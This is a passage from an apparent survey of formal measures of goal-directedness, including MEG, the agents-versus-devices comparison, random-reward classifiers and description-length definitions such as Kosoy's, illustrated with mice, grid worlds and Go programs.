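Computing MEG also requires the observer to be able to run other policies in the environment to find out what they would achieve, so a record of behaviour is not enough. The observer doesn't need a causal diagram of the environment. The backward calculation covers every state, so it is easy in a small grid but may be intractable in a large environment.

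### When the goal is unknown

An observer who suspects that a system has a goal, but doesn't know which, can take the highest MEG of any utility function in a chosen class. One way to define the class is to choose *target variables* and include every utility function that depends only on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three utility functions to consider, because all others are rescaled versions of them: getting the cheese is better, worse, or no different.

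For richer classes of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues represent the function with a neural network and adjust its parameters together with β. Roughly, each step raises the utility of outcomes that the real system reaches more often than the soft policy does, and lowers the utility of those it reaches less often. This search can stop at a utility function that is only locally best, so its result is a lower bound on the true score.

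The targets can include things that the system doesn't affect. Suppose a robot fetches whichever drink it is told to, which is tea half the time and coffee the other half. If the drink is the only target, the robot seems to have no preference and scores zero. It scores the full 0.69 if the instruction is also a target.

MacDermott and colleagues also use target variables to prove a theorem about instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to something else. Suppose a mouse's decisions affect whether it is full this evening only through whether it gets the cheese. Its MEG towards the cheese is then at least as high as its MEG towards being full. The proof converts any utility function over the later outcome into one over the earlier outcome. If the mouse ends up full with probability 0.9 after getting the cheese and 0.2 after missing it, a utility of 1 for being full is equivalent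 to 0.9 for getting the cheese and 0.2 for missing it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so they lead to the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues call the cheese a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because the mouse's behaviour looks the same as if it wanted cheese for its own sake.

The theorem holds only if the intermediate variable blocks every connection between the decisions and the later outcome, including connections through common causes. The mouse's final position in the original corridor does not meet this condition, because the cheese's location affects both where the mouse goes and whether it eats. A mouse that always finds the cheese finishes at each end half the time, so its MEG towards its final position is zero, while its MEG towards the cheese is 0.69.

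In an MDP, earlier decisions are connected to later outcomes only through the complete state at each moment in between. A system that is goal-directed towards an outcome next week must therefore also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's state, so an observer can look for evidence without waiting a week.

### Experiments in a windy grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. On each step, with probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square above where it intended to go. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They computed one MEG score for this known reward and another for the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find.

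In the first experiment, they made an optimal policy progressively noisier by replacing a fraction ε of its actions with random ones.

| Fraction of random actions (ε) | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes random, which a measure of goal-directedness should do. The gap between the columns is more surprising. The known-utility score is 2.4 when only one action in ten is random, although an optimal policy for the same reward scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because the known-utility score depends only on expected reward. Random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, and a soft policy that loses as much is far more erratic than an agent that takes the best action nine times in ten.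 The neural network can find a utility function with milder penalties, which predicts the agent much better.

In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
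| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal region grows, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a purpose. The known-utility score therefore roughly halves, with a small rise at the end. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares is harder to satisfy, so the same behaviour is stronger evidence for it. In the top row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known one. This shouldn't happen if the network can represent the true reward and the search finds the best fit, but the computed score is only a lower bound.

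The utility function found by such a search may not be the agent's real goal. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for imitation, the software library that MacDermott and colleagues adapted, uses a neural network to learn a reward function from an expert agent's behaviour in a smaller CliffWorld. An agent trained on the learned reward earned an average of 324.8 under the true reward, against 325.1 for the expert, and visited almost the same squares. Yet the learned reward was quite different from the true one, as it was almost as high just below the top row as in the top row itself, because the wind would soon blow the agent up from there. The result also depended on the class of reward functions used. A reward that was a linear function of the coordinates produced an average of only 115.9.

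### Hard cases

MEG doesn't depend on the sign of the utilities, so a mouse that finds the cheese two times in ten scores 0.19, the same as one that finds it eight times in ten. MacDermott and colleagues argue that the score reflects how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and that consistently missing the cheese by accident is as unlikely as consistently finding it. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random, which would give the first mouse −0.19. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a score for language models that is negative when they do worse than random.

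Adding a sign to the score helps only if the observer fixes the utility function in advance. If the observer instead searches a class that contains both *U* and −*U*, a system that minimises one maximises the other, so the best signed score is never negative. The critic who found the faulty proof preferred the unsigned version anyway, arguing that a measure of goal-directedness relative to human values should give a high score to a superintelligent system whether it promotes those values or works against them.

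The same critic objected that the guarantee of a maximum score covers only a *unique* optimal policy. Suppose a mouse has four doors to choose from and always takes the first. If only that door has cheese behind it, the mouse scores ln 4 = 1.39. If a second door also has cheese, the most random optimal policy chooses each of the two with probability ½, so the score drops to ln 2 = 0.69. If all four doors have cheese, the score is zero. MacDermott replied that the measure should work this way, because an agent that follows one of many optimal policies is more likely to be doing so by accident. The extreme case is a constant utility function, which makes every policy optimal.

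The critic also asked whether the score gives sensible values for policies that are only close to optimal. MacDermott thought, but had not checked, that above a random policy's expected utility the score rises as expected utility rises, and below that level it falls as expected utility rises. The formula for the mouse supports this. If we replace the 0.6 with a variable for expected utility, each β gives a straight line, and MEG at each point is the height of the highest line. MEG is therefore a convex curve with a minimum of zero at the random policy's expected utility.

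Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every policy is equally good at getting cheese there, so MEG is zero both for a mouse that searches eagerly for cheese and for one that wanders about. They point out that zero is the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. In their view, a score of zero there shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards cheese.

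In the original corridor, where another mouse could score 0.69, a zero is some evidence that this mouse isn't after the cheese. In the empty grid, a zero is no evidence either way because there is no cheese, and an observer would have to add some to find out what the mouse wants. An observer should therefore report the highest score that any policy could achieve for the utility function being tested. The general upper limit of ln *n* per decision can't replace this figure, because it is the same in the corridor and the empty grid.

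Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a cheese-craving stone, which can't move and so behaves the same way whatever it craves. They accept that the result about causal influence may already cover this case. In their next example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. They argue that the mouse's score depends on how one formalises the situation, because its choices lead to different states, even if those states all have the same utility.

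The worry seems misplaced when the utility function is known. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is zero however one draws the diagram. The worry has more force when the observer chooses target variables and searches for a goal. If the target is the mouse's route, a mouse that always enters the black hole from the left gets the full MEG of 0.69.

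### The choice of variables

The choice of variables also affects MEG in ordinary cases. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the utility function can depend on both prompt and reply, Shah's construction predicts every token (a word or piece of a word). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model scores ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats per token, even if its replies are gibberish. A model that picks its tokens partly at random scores less, but only because it is less predictable. A utility function equal to the log probability of each reply still reproduces that model's behaviour exactly at β = 1, so the score measures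 only how far the text is from random.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by choosing targets that exclude the actions, such as the squares in CliffWorld. That isn't always enough, because states can reveal actions. The mouse that always turns left scores zero if the target is the cheese and 0.69 if the target is where it ends up. The second score would be right if the mouse turns left because it likes the warmth at that end, but wrong if it does so because it has a stiff leg, and MEG gives the same score in both cases.

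Leaving out the variable that a system cares about lowers the score, and describing it too coarsely can do the same. If one of the four doors hides cheddar, another hides brie, and the mouse always takes the cheddar, it scores 0.69 when the target variable is "any cheese" and 1.39 when it is the kind of cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regard MEG as a measure of the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and a low score doesn't establish that a system has no goal. The evidence also comes only from situations that the system meets, so two policies that differ in a single early move can end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

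One of Arghal and colleagues' mazes shows how much a MEG score can depend on the chosen target. Two routes to the goal square were equally short, and one passed a key that had no use. Their language-model agent picked up the key on 67% of runs. If we treat each run as one choice between the routes, the model's MEG towards the key is about 0.06 nats out of a possible 0.69. This assumes that the model would otherwise have taken each route equally often, which may not be true. Its paths did, however, differ substantially from those it took in identical mazes without the key. An observer who tested only for "reaches the goal" would have missed the preference for the key, because both routes satisfy that goal equally well.

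## Comparing a goal with rival explanations

MEG compares a goal only with chance, so it can't distinguish the mouse that likes the warm end of the corridor from the one with a stiff leg. Other measures test whether the goal explains the behaviour better than a stronger rival, such as the rule "turn left".

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call these two kinds of explanation *agents* and *devices*. A device is a policy written directly as an input-output rule. An agent is a utility function plus an error rate ε. At each step, the agent takes one of the best actions for its utility function with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε.

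An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to test, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. The probability of the behaviour if the system is a device is

*M*_device = Σ *w*_d P(behaviour | device *d*),

where the weights *w*_d say how plausible each rule was beforehand and add up to 1. *M*_agent is the same kind of average over goals and error rates. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

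P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device).

Suppose we watch a mouse in the corridor for ten runs, five with the cheese on each side. The device has a separate, unknown probability of going left for each position of the cheese. The agent wants cheese and has a single unknown error rate. Like Orseau and colleagues, we treat all values of these unknowns as equally likely before the first run.

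| Behaviour over ten runs | Probability as a device | Probability as an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 1/36 | 1/11 | 3.3 to 1 for agent |
| Towards it four times in five on each side | 1/900 | 1/495 | 1.8 to 1 for agent |
| Always left | 1/36 | 1/2,772 | 77 to 1 for device |

The agent explanation does better in the first row because it learns one error rate for both sides of the corridor, while the device has to learn about each side separately. This advantage grows with the number of situations. In a corridor with 1,000 distinguishable situations, each visited once, the device can never reuse what it has learned, so it gives every move a probability of one half and its total log loss is 693 nats. If the mouse always finds the cheese, the agent explanation's total log loss is only ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats.

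Because ε can be anything from 0 to 1, a mouse that always walks away from the cheese can be described as one that wants the cheese but always makes the wrong move, so it gets the same 1/11. MEG has the same limitation.

The always-left mouse also shows how much the result depends on which explanations the observer includes. If we add the left end of the corridor as a second possible goal, with equal weight, the odds change from 77 to 1 in favour of a device to 1.6 to 1 in favour of an agent. If we then add a second device that ignores the cheese, the odds favour a device again, but only by 1.3 to 1. The data can hardly distinguish between the warm end and the stiff leg as explanations.

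### Stones, thermostats and Go

Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call their definition of agency relative. They illustrate it with three of Dennett's examples. In one, a thrown stone follows a parabola. The device description is better here because Newton's laws predict the path directly, whereas if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it takes that particular path.

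A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

Their last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This neural network takes a board position and outputs a move, and it plays well even without the search used by the full program. It is as purely reactive as the thermostat, but describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. So a system can be reactive and still be much easier to describe as an agent.

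The short description is useful only to an observer who can work out which moves tend to win. Someone who knows nothing about Go can't use it to predict anything. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) reject this approach. They argue that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it isn't an objective feature of the system. They also think that behaviour is misleading evidence, because the best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck, and most people would deny that a thermostat is an agent however well it does its job. They instead propose a necessary condition on the mechanism: the system's past activity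 must change how it transforms its inputs.

AlphaGo's policy network would presumably fail this test, because its weights stay fixed while it plays. That seems a serious drawback if the aim is to predict what a system will do, since the network will still beat an opponent who doesn't think of it as trying to win. The dependence on the observer is also limited. Two observers who agree on the lists of devices and goals, and on how to weight them, will calculate the same probability of "agent", though they can reasonably disagree about the lists.

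### Trajectories in a grid world

To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle by hand around a grid containing walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. Each balloon was a possible goal. The possible devices chose a direction using only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations, and about 280 trillion rules even if we count only those that always choose the same move in a given situation.

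The table gives the cost of each trajectory in nats, which is minus the log of its probability, so lower is better.

| Trajectory | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to the green one | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if the goal may change |
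| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight ahead, turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight walk, the agent explanation needs 6.85 fewer nats, so the odds in its favour are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. It needs 11.31 nats because the observer doesn't know which of the four balloons is the goal (ln 4), has to learn the error rate (ln 20 for 19 perfect moves), and can't predict which way the triangle will go when two moves are equally good (ln 2 each time). A perfect walk of 19 moves with ten such ties would need ln 4 + ln 20 + 10 ln 2 = 11.31 nats.

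The detour is a clumsier pursuit of a balloon, yet the odds for "agent" are much higher, at about 98,000 to 1. This is because the trajectory is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident, so there is more evidence for an agent. The comparison gives the probability that the system is an agent, which can be close to 1 even if the system pursues its goal badly. The inferred error rate is a better measure of *how* goal-directed the triangle is.

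An agent with one fixed goal would have to be very incompetent to head for one balloon and then turn towards another, so the device explanation of that trajectory is favoured by 28 nats. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, the agent explanation is favoured by 34 nats. If the goal never changes, allowing for changes weakens the agent explanation only slightly, by at most ln 51, or 3.9 nats, after 50 steps.

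For circling and wall-following, the comparison favours a simple rule over a goal. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts each of the wall-follower's moves. "It wants to avoid walls" may also sound like a natural description, but the experiment didn't test it directly because wall avoidance wasn't on the list of goals.

The random walk gets a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but this only means that the device explanation predicted the walk less badly than the goal explanation. Both did worse than chance. A forecaster who gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have had a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is lower than that of either explanation. An observer should therefore check both explanations against chance before relying on the comparison.

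### When every program counts as a device

The lists in the grid world were small and hand-picked. Orseau and colleagues also consider the most general choice, the *Solomonoff prior*, which treats every computer program as a device and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. This seems to remove the arbitrariness, but it also weakens the distinction between devices and agents.

One of these programs is an interpreter, which takes any goal, works out the best actions and outputs them. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, any agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to write down is also a device of about ℓ + *c* bits. The device explanation can therefore never be worse than the agent explanation by more than a factor of 2^*c*, no matter what the system does or how long we watch it. If *c* is 1,000, we could still become nearly certain that the system is an agent, but *c* depends on the programming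 language, not on the system. In a language with a built-in planner, *c* would be close to zero, and the agent explanation could never be much better than the device explanation.

If goals can also be arbitrary programs and agents can be free of errors, Shah's construction turns any deterministic device into an agent with only a few more bits. This gives a similar bound in the other direction.

AlphaGo's network no longer looks special under this prior. "Search for the moves that win at Go" is a short program and counts as a device like any other. What's wrong with it as a mechanical explanation is that it would take far too long to run. The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, penalises programs for this. In the version that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced, a program *p* that outputs the sequence *x* in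 *t* steps contributes

2^−ℓ(*p*) / *t*(*p*, *x*)

to the probability of *x*, so every doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. A search that takes 2^100 steps pays 100 bits for it. Filan and colleagues prove that all the sequences that no program can output within *t* steps share a total probability of at most 1/*t*.

With this prior, redescribing an agent as a device can greatly lower its weight, because the device is penalised for the time it spends planning. The agent explanation has no such penalty, so a device can be mistaken for an agent. For example, a 100-bit reflex that needs 2^30 steps (about a billion) has a weight of 2^−130 as a device. Described as an agent whose goal is to act like that reflex, it might take 110 bits and have a weight of 2^−110, about a million times greater, so it would count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues foresee that everything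 may then look like an agent, and suggest, as one possible correction, giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ.

The correction works in this case. The copied goal's weight drops to 2^−220, while a simple 40-bit goal that explained the same behaviour would have a weight of 2^−80 and still outweigh the device. But a 70-bit goal would have a weight of 2^−140, which is less than the device's. Nothing about the system determines whether the exponent should be 2 or 1.5, and some verdicts will depend on that choice.

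Neither prior is practical, because no program can compute the Solomonoff prior and the algorithm that Filan and colleagues give for their speed prior takes doubly exponential time. Anyone who applies the method has to pick a limited set of devices and goals, as in the grid world, and defend the choice.

### Random goals against random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy might have come about. Someone might have drawn a reward function at random and then picked a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. Or someone might have drawn the policy itself at random, with every policy equally likely. The score is the ratio

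*G*(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, an earlier forum post, also defined a policy's coherence by sampling rewards at random.

Suppose a mouse starts at a fork. Going left takes it to L, where the run ends. Going right takes it to a second fork, where it chooses between A and B. The rewards at L, A and B are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there is no discounting. A policy specifies a choice at both forks, even if the mouse never reaches the second, so there are four policies.

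| Policy | Probability with a random reward | Probability as a random policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then A | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4/3 |
| Right, then B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4/3 |
| Left (would have chosen A) | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Left (would have chosen B) | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Each end is the best of the three with probability 1/3. If L is the best, the mouse should go left, and A and B are equally likely to be the better choice at the fork it never reaches. Going right scores higher because it leads to two ends, and for most random rewards one of those two is the best. If the right-hand path led to nine ends instead of two, the scores would be 1.8 for going right and 0.2 for going left.

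A mouse that wants only what is at L, and goes straight there every time, scores lower than the average random policy, which is strange for a measure of goal-directedness. MEG would give this mouse the maximum score for a utility function that rewards only L. Xu and Rivera's score measures how typical a policy is of systems with goals, assuming every goal is equally likely, so a system with an unusual goal can score badly however single-mindedly it pursues that goal.

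Xu and Rivera describe their random policies as a rough stand-in for Orseau and colleagues' devices, but random policies are also a weaker rival explanation than devices. A random draw is no more likely to produce "always turn left" than any arbitrary list of turns, so the comparison gives a simple reflex no extra weight for being simple.

To exclude contrived rewards, Xu and Rivera add a third way of drawing a policy, in which only a few randomly chosen states or transitions have more than a tiny reward. A policy that is optimal for such a *sparse* reward should have to look further ahead, because there is little reward nearby. They can then compare sparse rewards with random policies or with *dense* rewards, which are spread over every state or transition. The mouse at the fork is too simple to show a difference between sparse and dense rewards. If one randomly chosen end has a random reward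 and the other two have tiny random ones, each end is still equally likely to be the best, and all four scores stay the same.

### What the classifiers learned

Nobody can list every reward function in a realistic environment, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a probability *p* that a policy came from a random reward, the estimated ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). For a mouse that goes right, a perfect classifier would assign a probability of 4/7, which gives the 4/3 in the table.

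They tried this first on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states and four actions, where every action had only one possible outcome and the agent could always stay where it was. They computed the best policy for half of the MDPs and used random policies for the rest. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in some state forever, and the next was how many other states it could reach directly from the states it visited. Policies from random rewards stayed put less often and could reach more states directly.

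Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that their score is linked to the power-seeking expected of goal-directed agents. But the example of the mouse at the fork shows that a preference for open options follows from the definition, so finding that preference can't confirm that the definition is right. The structure of the environment mattered a lot too. When they randomised the outcomes of actions, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly, which would give every policy a score near 1. Their classifiers also couldn't separate sparse from dense rewards in the small MDPs.

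In Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi collects a passenger and drops them off, a neural network learned to tell 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then tested whether the network had learned anything about goals. They changed 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The network's ratings should have dropped, but they barely changed. The ratings also stayed the same when actions were swapped throughout the policy but the taxi was left parked wherever it had been parked before. The network was probably measuring how often the taxi stood still. Xu and Rivera report this as negative evidence and call their Taxi results inconclusive.

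Their last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, with the training loss covering every token for some copies (dense) and one or ten random tokens for others (sparse). They trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activations, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It correctly rated the one-token models the most sparse, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones, and its accuracy on the dense models was above 70%. It also rated a model trained on human preferences between whole answers as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

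It is hard to see how this measures goal-directedness. A sparse reward in a maze calls for planning because the agent gets no reward until it reaches a particular place. A language model trained on one random token is still learning to predict the next token of a given text, and no token is a reward for earlier choices. The loss on a random token is also, on average, the same as the loss on all of them, so the sparse and dense copies were learning the same task, but the sparse ones had a noisier signal. The classifier may well have detected traces of that noise. Xu and Rivera warn that it might be responding to quirks of fine-tuning, and that they had no independent way of knowing which models were more goal-directed. The experiment also relied on activations, so it didn't measure goal-directedness from behaviour.

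### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

Both measures assume the observer knows how the system's environment works. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the observer attribute a goal and beliefs together, as Dennett does. In this framework, the beliefs are a model of the environment, which may be wrong, and the goal is an event that the system tries to make happen at least once.

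McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal policy for some combination of this kind. One combination that always works has the system believe that a single departure from its usual behaviour would rule out success for ever. The always-left mouse, for example, could believe that turning right even once means never eating again. They call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" and a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

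The theorem rules out a yes-or-no test of whether behaviour is optimal for some goal. It is less of a problem for a comparison of probabilities, since Orseau and colleagues already agree that every system can be described both with a goal and without one, and only ask which description is better. But the theorem implies that the result of the comparison depends entirely on the weights. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot yet rank attributions, and they suspect that the solution lies in the limits on a system's memory and computing power.

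Memory limits can also make a random policy the only optimal one. A driver who has to take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether they have already passed one, will fail if they always turn off or never turn off. Their best plan is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Some behaviour that looks like error may therefore be the best a limited system can do.

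Examining a system's internal states can also narrow down the attributions. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows these states, and ask whether each one can stand for a belief. The beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires when new inputs arrive, and the actions must be optimal given those beliefs. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' comparison of predictions, this tests consistency, so a system can pass even if its beliefs are false.

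Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour may not mean much. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can attribute suitable beliefs and a goal to any deterministic system that keeps itself or its surroundings within some desired range, even a doorstop. But a doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues think this difference separates trivial attributions from ones worth taking seriously, but they don't yet have a way to measure it. The observer must also choose where the system ends and its environment begins, what the system is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it.

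## Whether a goal is a shorter description of the behaviour

Suppose a mouse lives in a maze of 10 by 10 squares and always takes the shortest route to the exit. We could describe its behaviour by listing a move for every square. With four possible directions, each move takes 2 bits, so the whole list takes 200 bits. We could also say that the mouse wants to reach the exit. Specifying which of the 100 squares is the exit takes about 7 bits, and a planner that can find the shortest route to any square can then work out each move.

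If the planner is 500 bits long, the goal saves nothing here, because 507 is more than 200. But the planner stays the same length as the maze grows. In a maze of 100 by 100 squares, the table takes 20,000 bits, while the exit and the planner take 514. (Both descriptions assume that we have a map of the maze.)

Michele Campolo, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that shortening the description in this way is a sign of goal-directed behaviour. Most tables can't be shortened like this. There are fewer than 2^190 programs shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the possible 200-bit tables has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Many reward functions don't shorten the description either. A reward that gives every square a different value, with no pattern, takes at least as long to write down as the table, and Campolo wouldn't count it as a goal.

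Mistakes make the description longer. In the larger maze, recording a wrong turn takes about 15 bits, mostly to say where it happened. A mouse that goes wrong on 100 squares takes about 2,000 bits to describe, and using the goal still shortens the description by 18,000 bits. Orseau and colleagues were in effect measuring the same kind of reduction, because an efficient code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits to record an event of probability *p*.

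Campolo also warned about safety, because when a short goal generates a lot of behaviour, a small error in specifying the goal can have very large effects. Changing one bit of the table alters the mouse's move on one square, whereas changing one bit of the exit's address sends the mouse to the wrong place from almost everywhere.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises two objections to measuring agency by compression. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is a single bit, and no goal can shorten that, even if the system cares a great deal about the result. The measure also depends only on what the system actually does.

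### Short descriptions without a goal

The rule "always do A" is even shorter than the maze-runner's goal, but a system that follows it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Campolo accepted this counterexample and gave a partial reply. We could call doing A the system's goal, but the system pursues it badly because it lacks robustness, meaning that it does nothing to make sure it can still do A if something goes wrong. A mouse that wanted to reach the left end of the corridor would look for a way round a block in its path, while a mouse with a stiff leg would walk into the block.

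Another suggestion was that the rule is too *local* to be a goal, because it concerns only the system's own output. Campolo thought locality was a useful way to separate these cases, but didn't agree that every goal with a short description has to be about the outside world.

Either reply requires more than a length in bits: a test in changed circumstances, or a decision about what counts as an outcome.

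*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite intuition, that if a short formula describes an entity's behaviour, the entity is not an agent. This correctly excludes the policy "always do A". It is compatible with Campolo's intuition if we require a simple goal that leads to complicated behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, tried to build a definition from that requirement but ran into a difficulty.

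### Why behaviour is hardly more complex than its goal

Kosoy attributes a *prior* to the system as well as a utility function. The prior, ζ, represents the system's beliefs before it has observed anything, and gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. It seems natural to say that a policy π is goal-directed if its description length *K*(π) is much greater than that of some utility function *U* and prior ζ for which it is optimal. But an interpreter that turns any goal into a policy limits this difference, as it limited the comparison of agents with devices. If a program can carry out the instruction "follow the optimal policy for *U* and ζ", then

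*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*U*) + *K*(ζ) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of a planner that works for any goal.

The mouse in the larger maze shows the problem. Its table of moves takes up 20,000 bits, but the description length of its policy is at most 514 bits, because the planner can compute every move from the location of the exit.

Description length doesn't count the computation that a planner does. One of Campolo's readers gave the example of a chess program in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. Recognising checkmate might take 100 bytes of code, the training program 50,000 bytes, and the trained neural network a billion. The description length of the finished player is still at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program of that length could train the network for a year and then run it.

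### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's first solution was to charge for computation. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with

E[*U* | π′, ζ] ≥ E[*U* | π, ζ]

also satisfies

*C*(π′) ≥ *C*(*U*) + *D*(ζ₀‖ζ) + *g*.

The first condition selects the policies that do at least as well as π under the utility function *U* and the beliefs ζ. In the second, *C* measures complexity, including computing time and memory, and *D*(ζ₀‖ζ) is a penalty for unusual beliefs. So *g* is the complexity of the least complex policy that does at least as well as π, minus the combined complexity of the goal and the beliefs.

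*C* has five components: the length of a program that constructs the policy, the time and memory that this program needs, and the time and memory that the finished policy needs to choose an action. Running the program corresponds roughly to training a system, and running the policy corresponds to using it. Kosoy takes the logarithm of the times, which penalises long searches in the same way as the speed prior. She then takes a weighted sum of the components.

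Under this measure, a policy can take far more bits than its goal, because recognising success is often much easier than achieving it. Suppose a Go program takes 10,000 bits. The table shows invented figures for some goals an observer might attribute to it.

| Goal | Cost of goal and beliefs | Cheapest policy that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Go | 300 | 8,000 | 7,700 |
| Place stones near the edge | 200 | 250 | 50 |
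| Make exactly the moves that this program makes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Nothing matters | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The program's score is the largest difference over all possible goals and beliefs. If no other goal gives a larger difference than winning at Go, the score is 7,700.

On Kosoy's measure, no policy can score more than its own complexity, because every policy does as well as itself. "Always do A" therefore scores close to zero, which resolves the counterexample to Campolo's proposal. But a mouse that always walks to the cheese in the corridor also scores close to zero, because "go where the cheese is" is a short rule. MEG gives the same mouse the highest possible score. Kosoy's measure gives a high score only when the goal takes a complex policy to achieve, and a simple one is enough in the corridor.

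### A utility that copies the policy

One reader doubted that the definition could exclude the trivial utility function that rewards a policy's own actions. A short program, or *wrapper*, can turn any such function back into the policy. Any way of shortening the function would therefore shorten the policy too, so the policy could never be much more complex than the function.

Kosoy agreed that this is true of copied rewards and said her definition rejects them for that reason. In the table, the copied goal's description is as long as the program, so the difference is zero. Under the definition, the observer can use any utility function, and a high score comes from one with a much shorter description than the policy, such as winning at Go. A system gets a low score if the copied utility is the best explanation of its behaviour.

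The observer could also try to encode the policy in the beliefs, as in McGregor and colleagues' construction. The penalty *D*(ζ₀‖ζ) is meant to prevent this by measuring how far the beliefs depart from a default prior, ζ₀, which gives higher probability to environments that take less computation. If the default gives the cheese an equal chance of being on the left or the right, the penalty is 0.74 bits for a mouse that is 90% sure the cheese is on the left, and infinite for a mouse that is completely certain.

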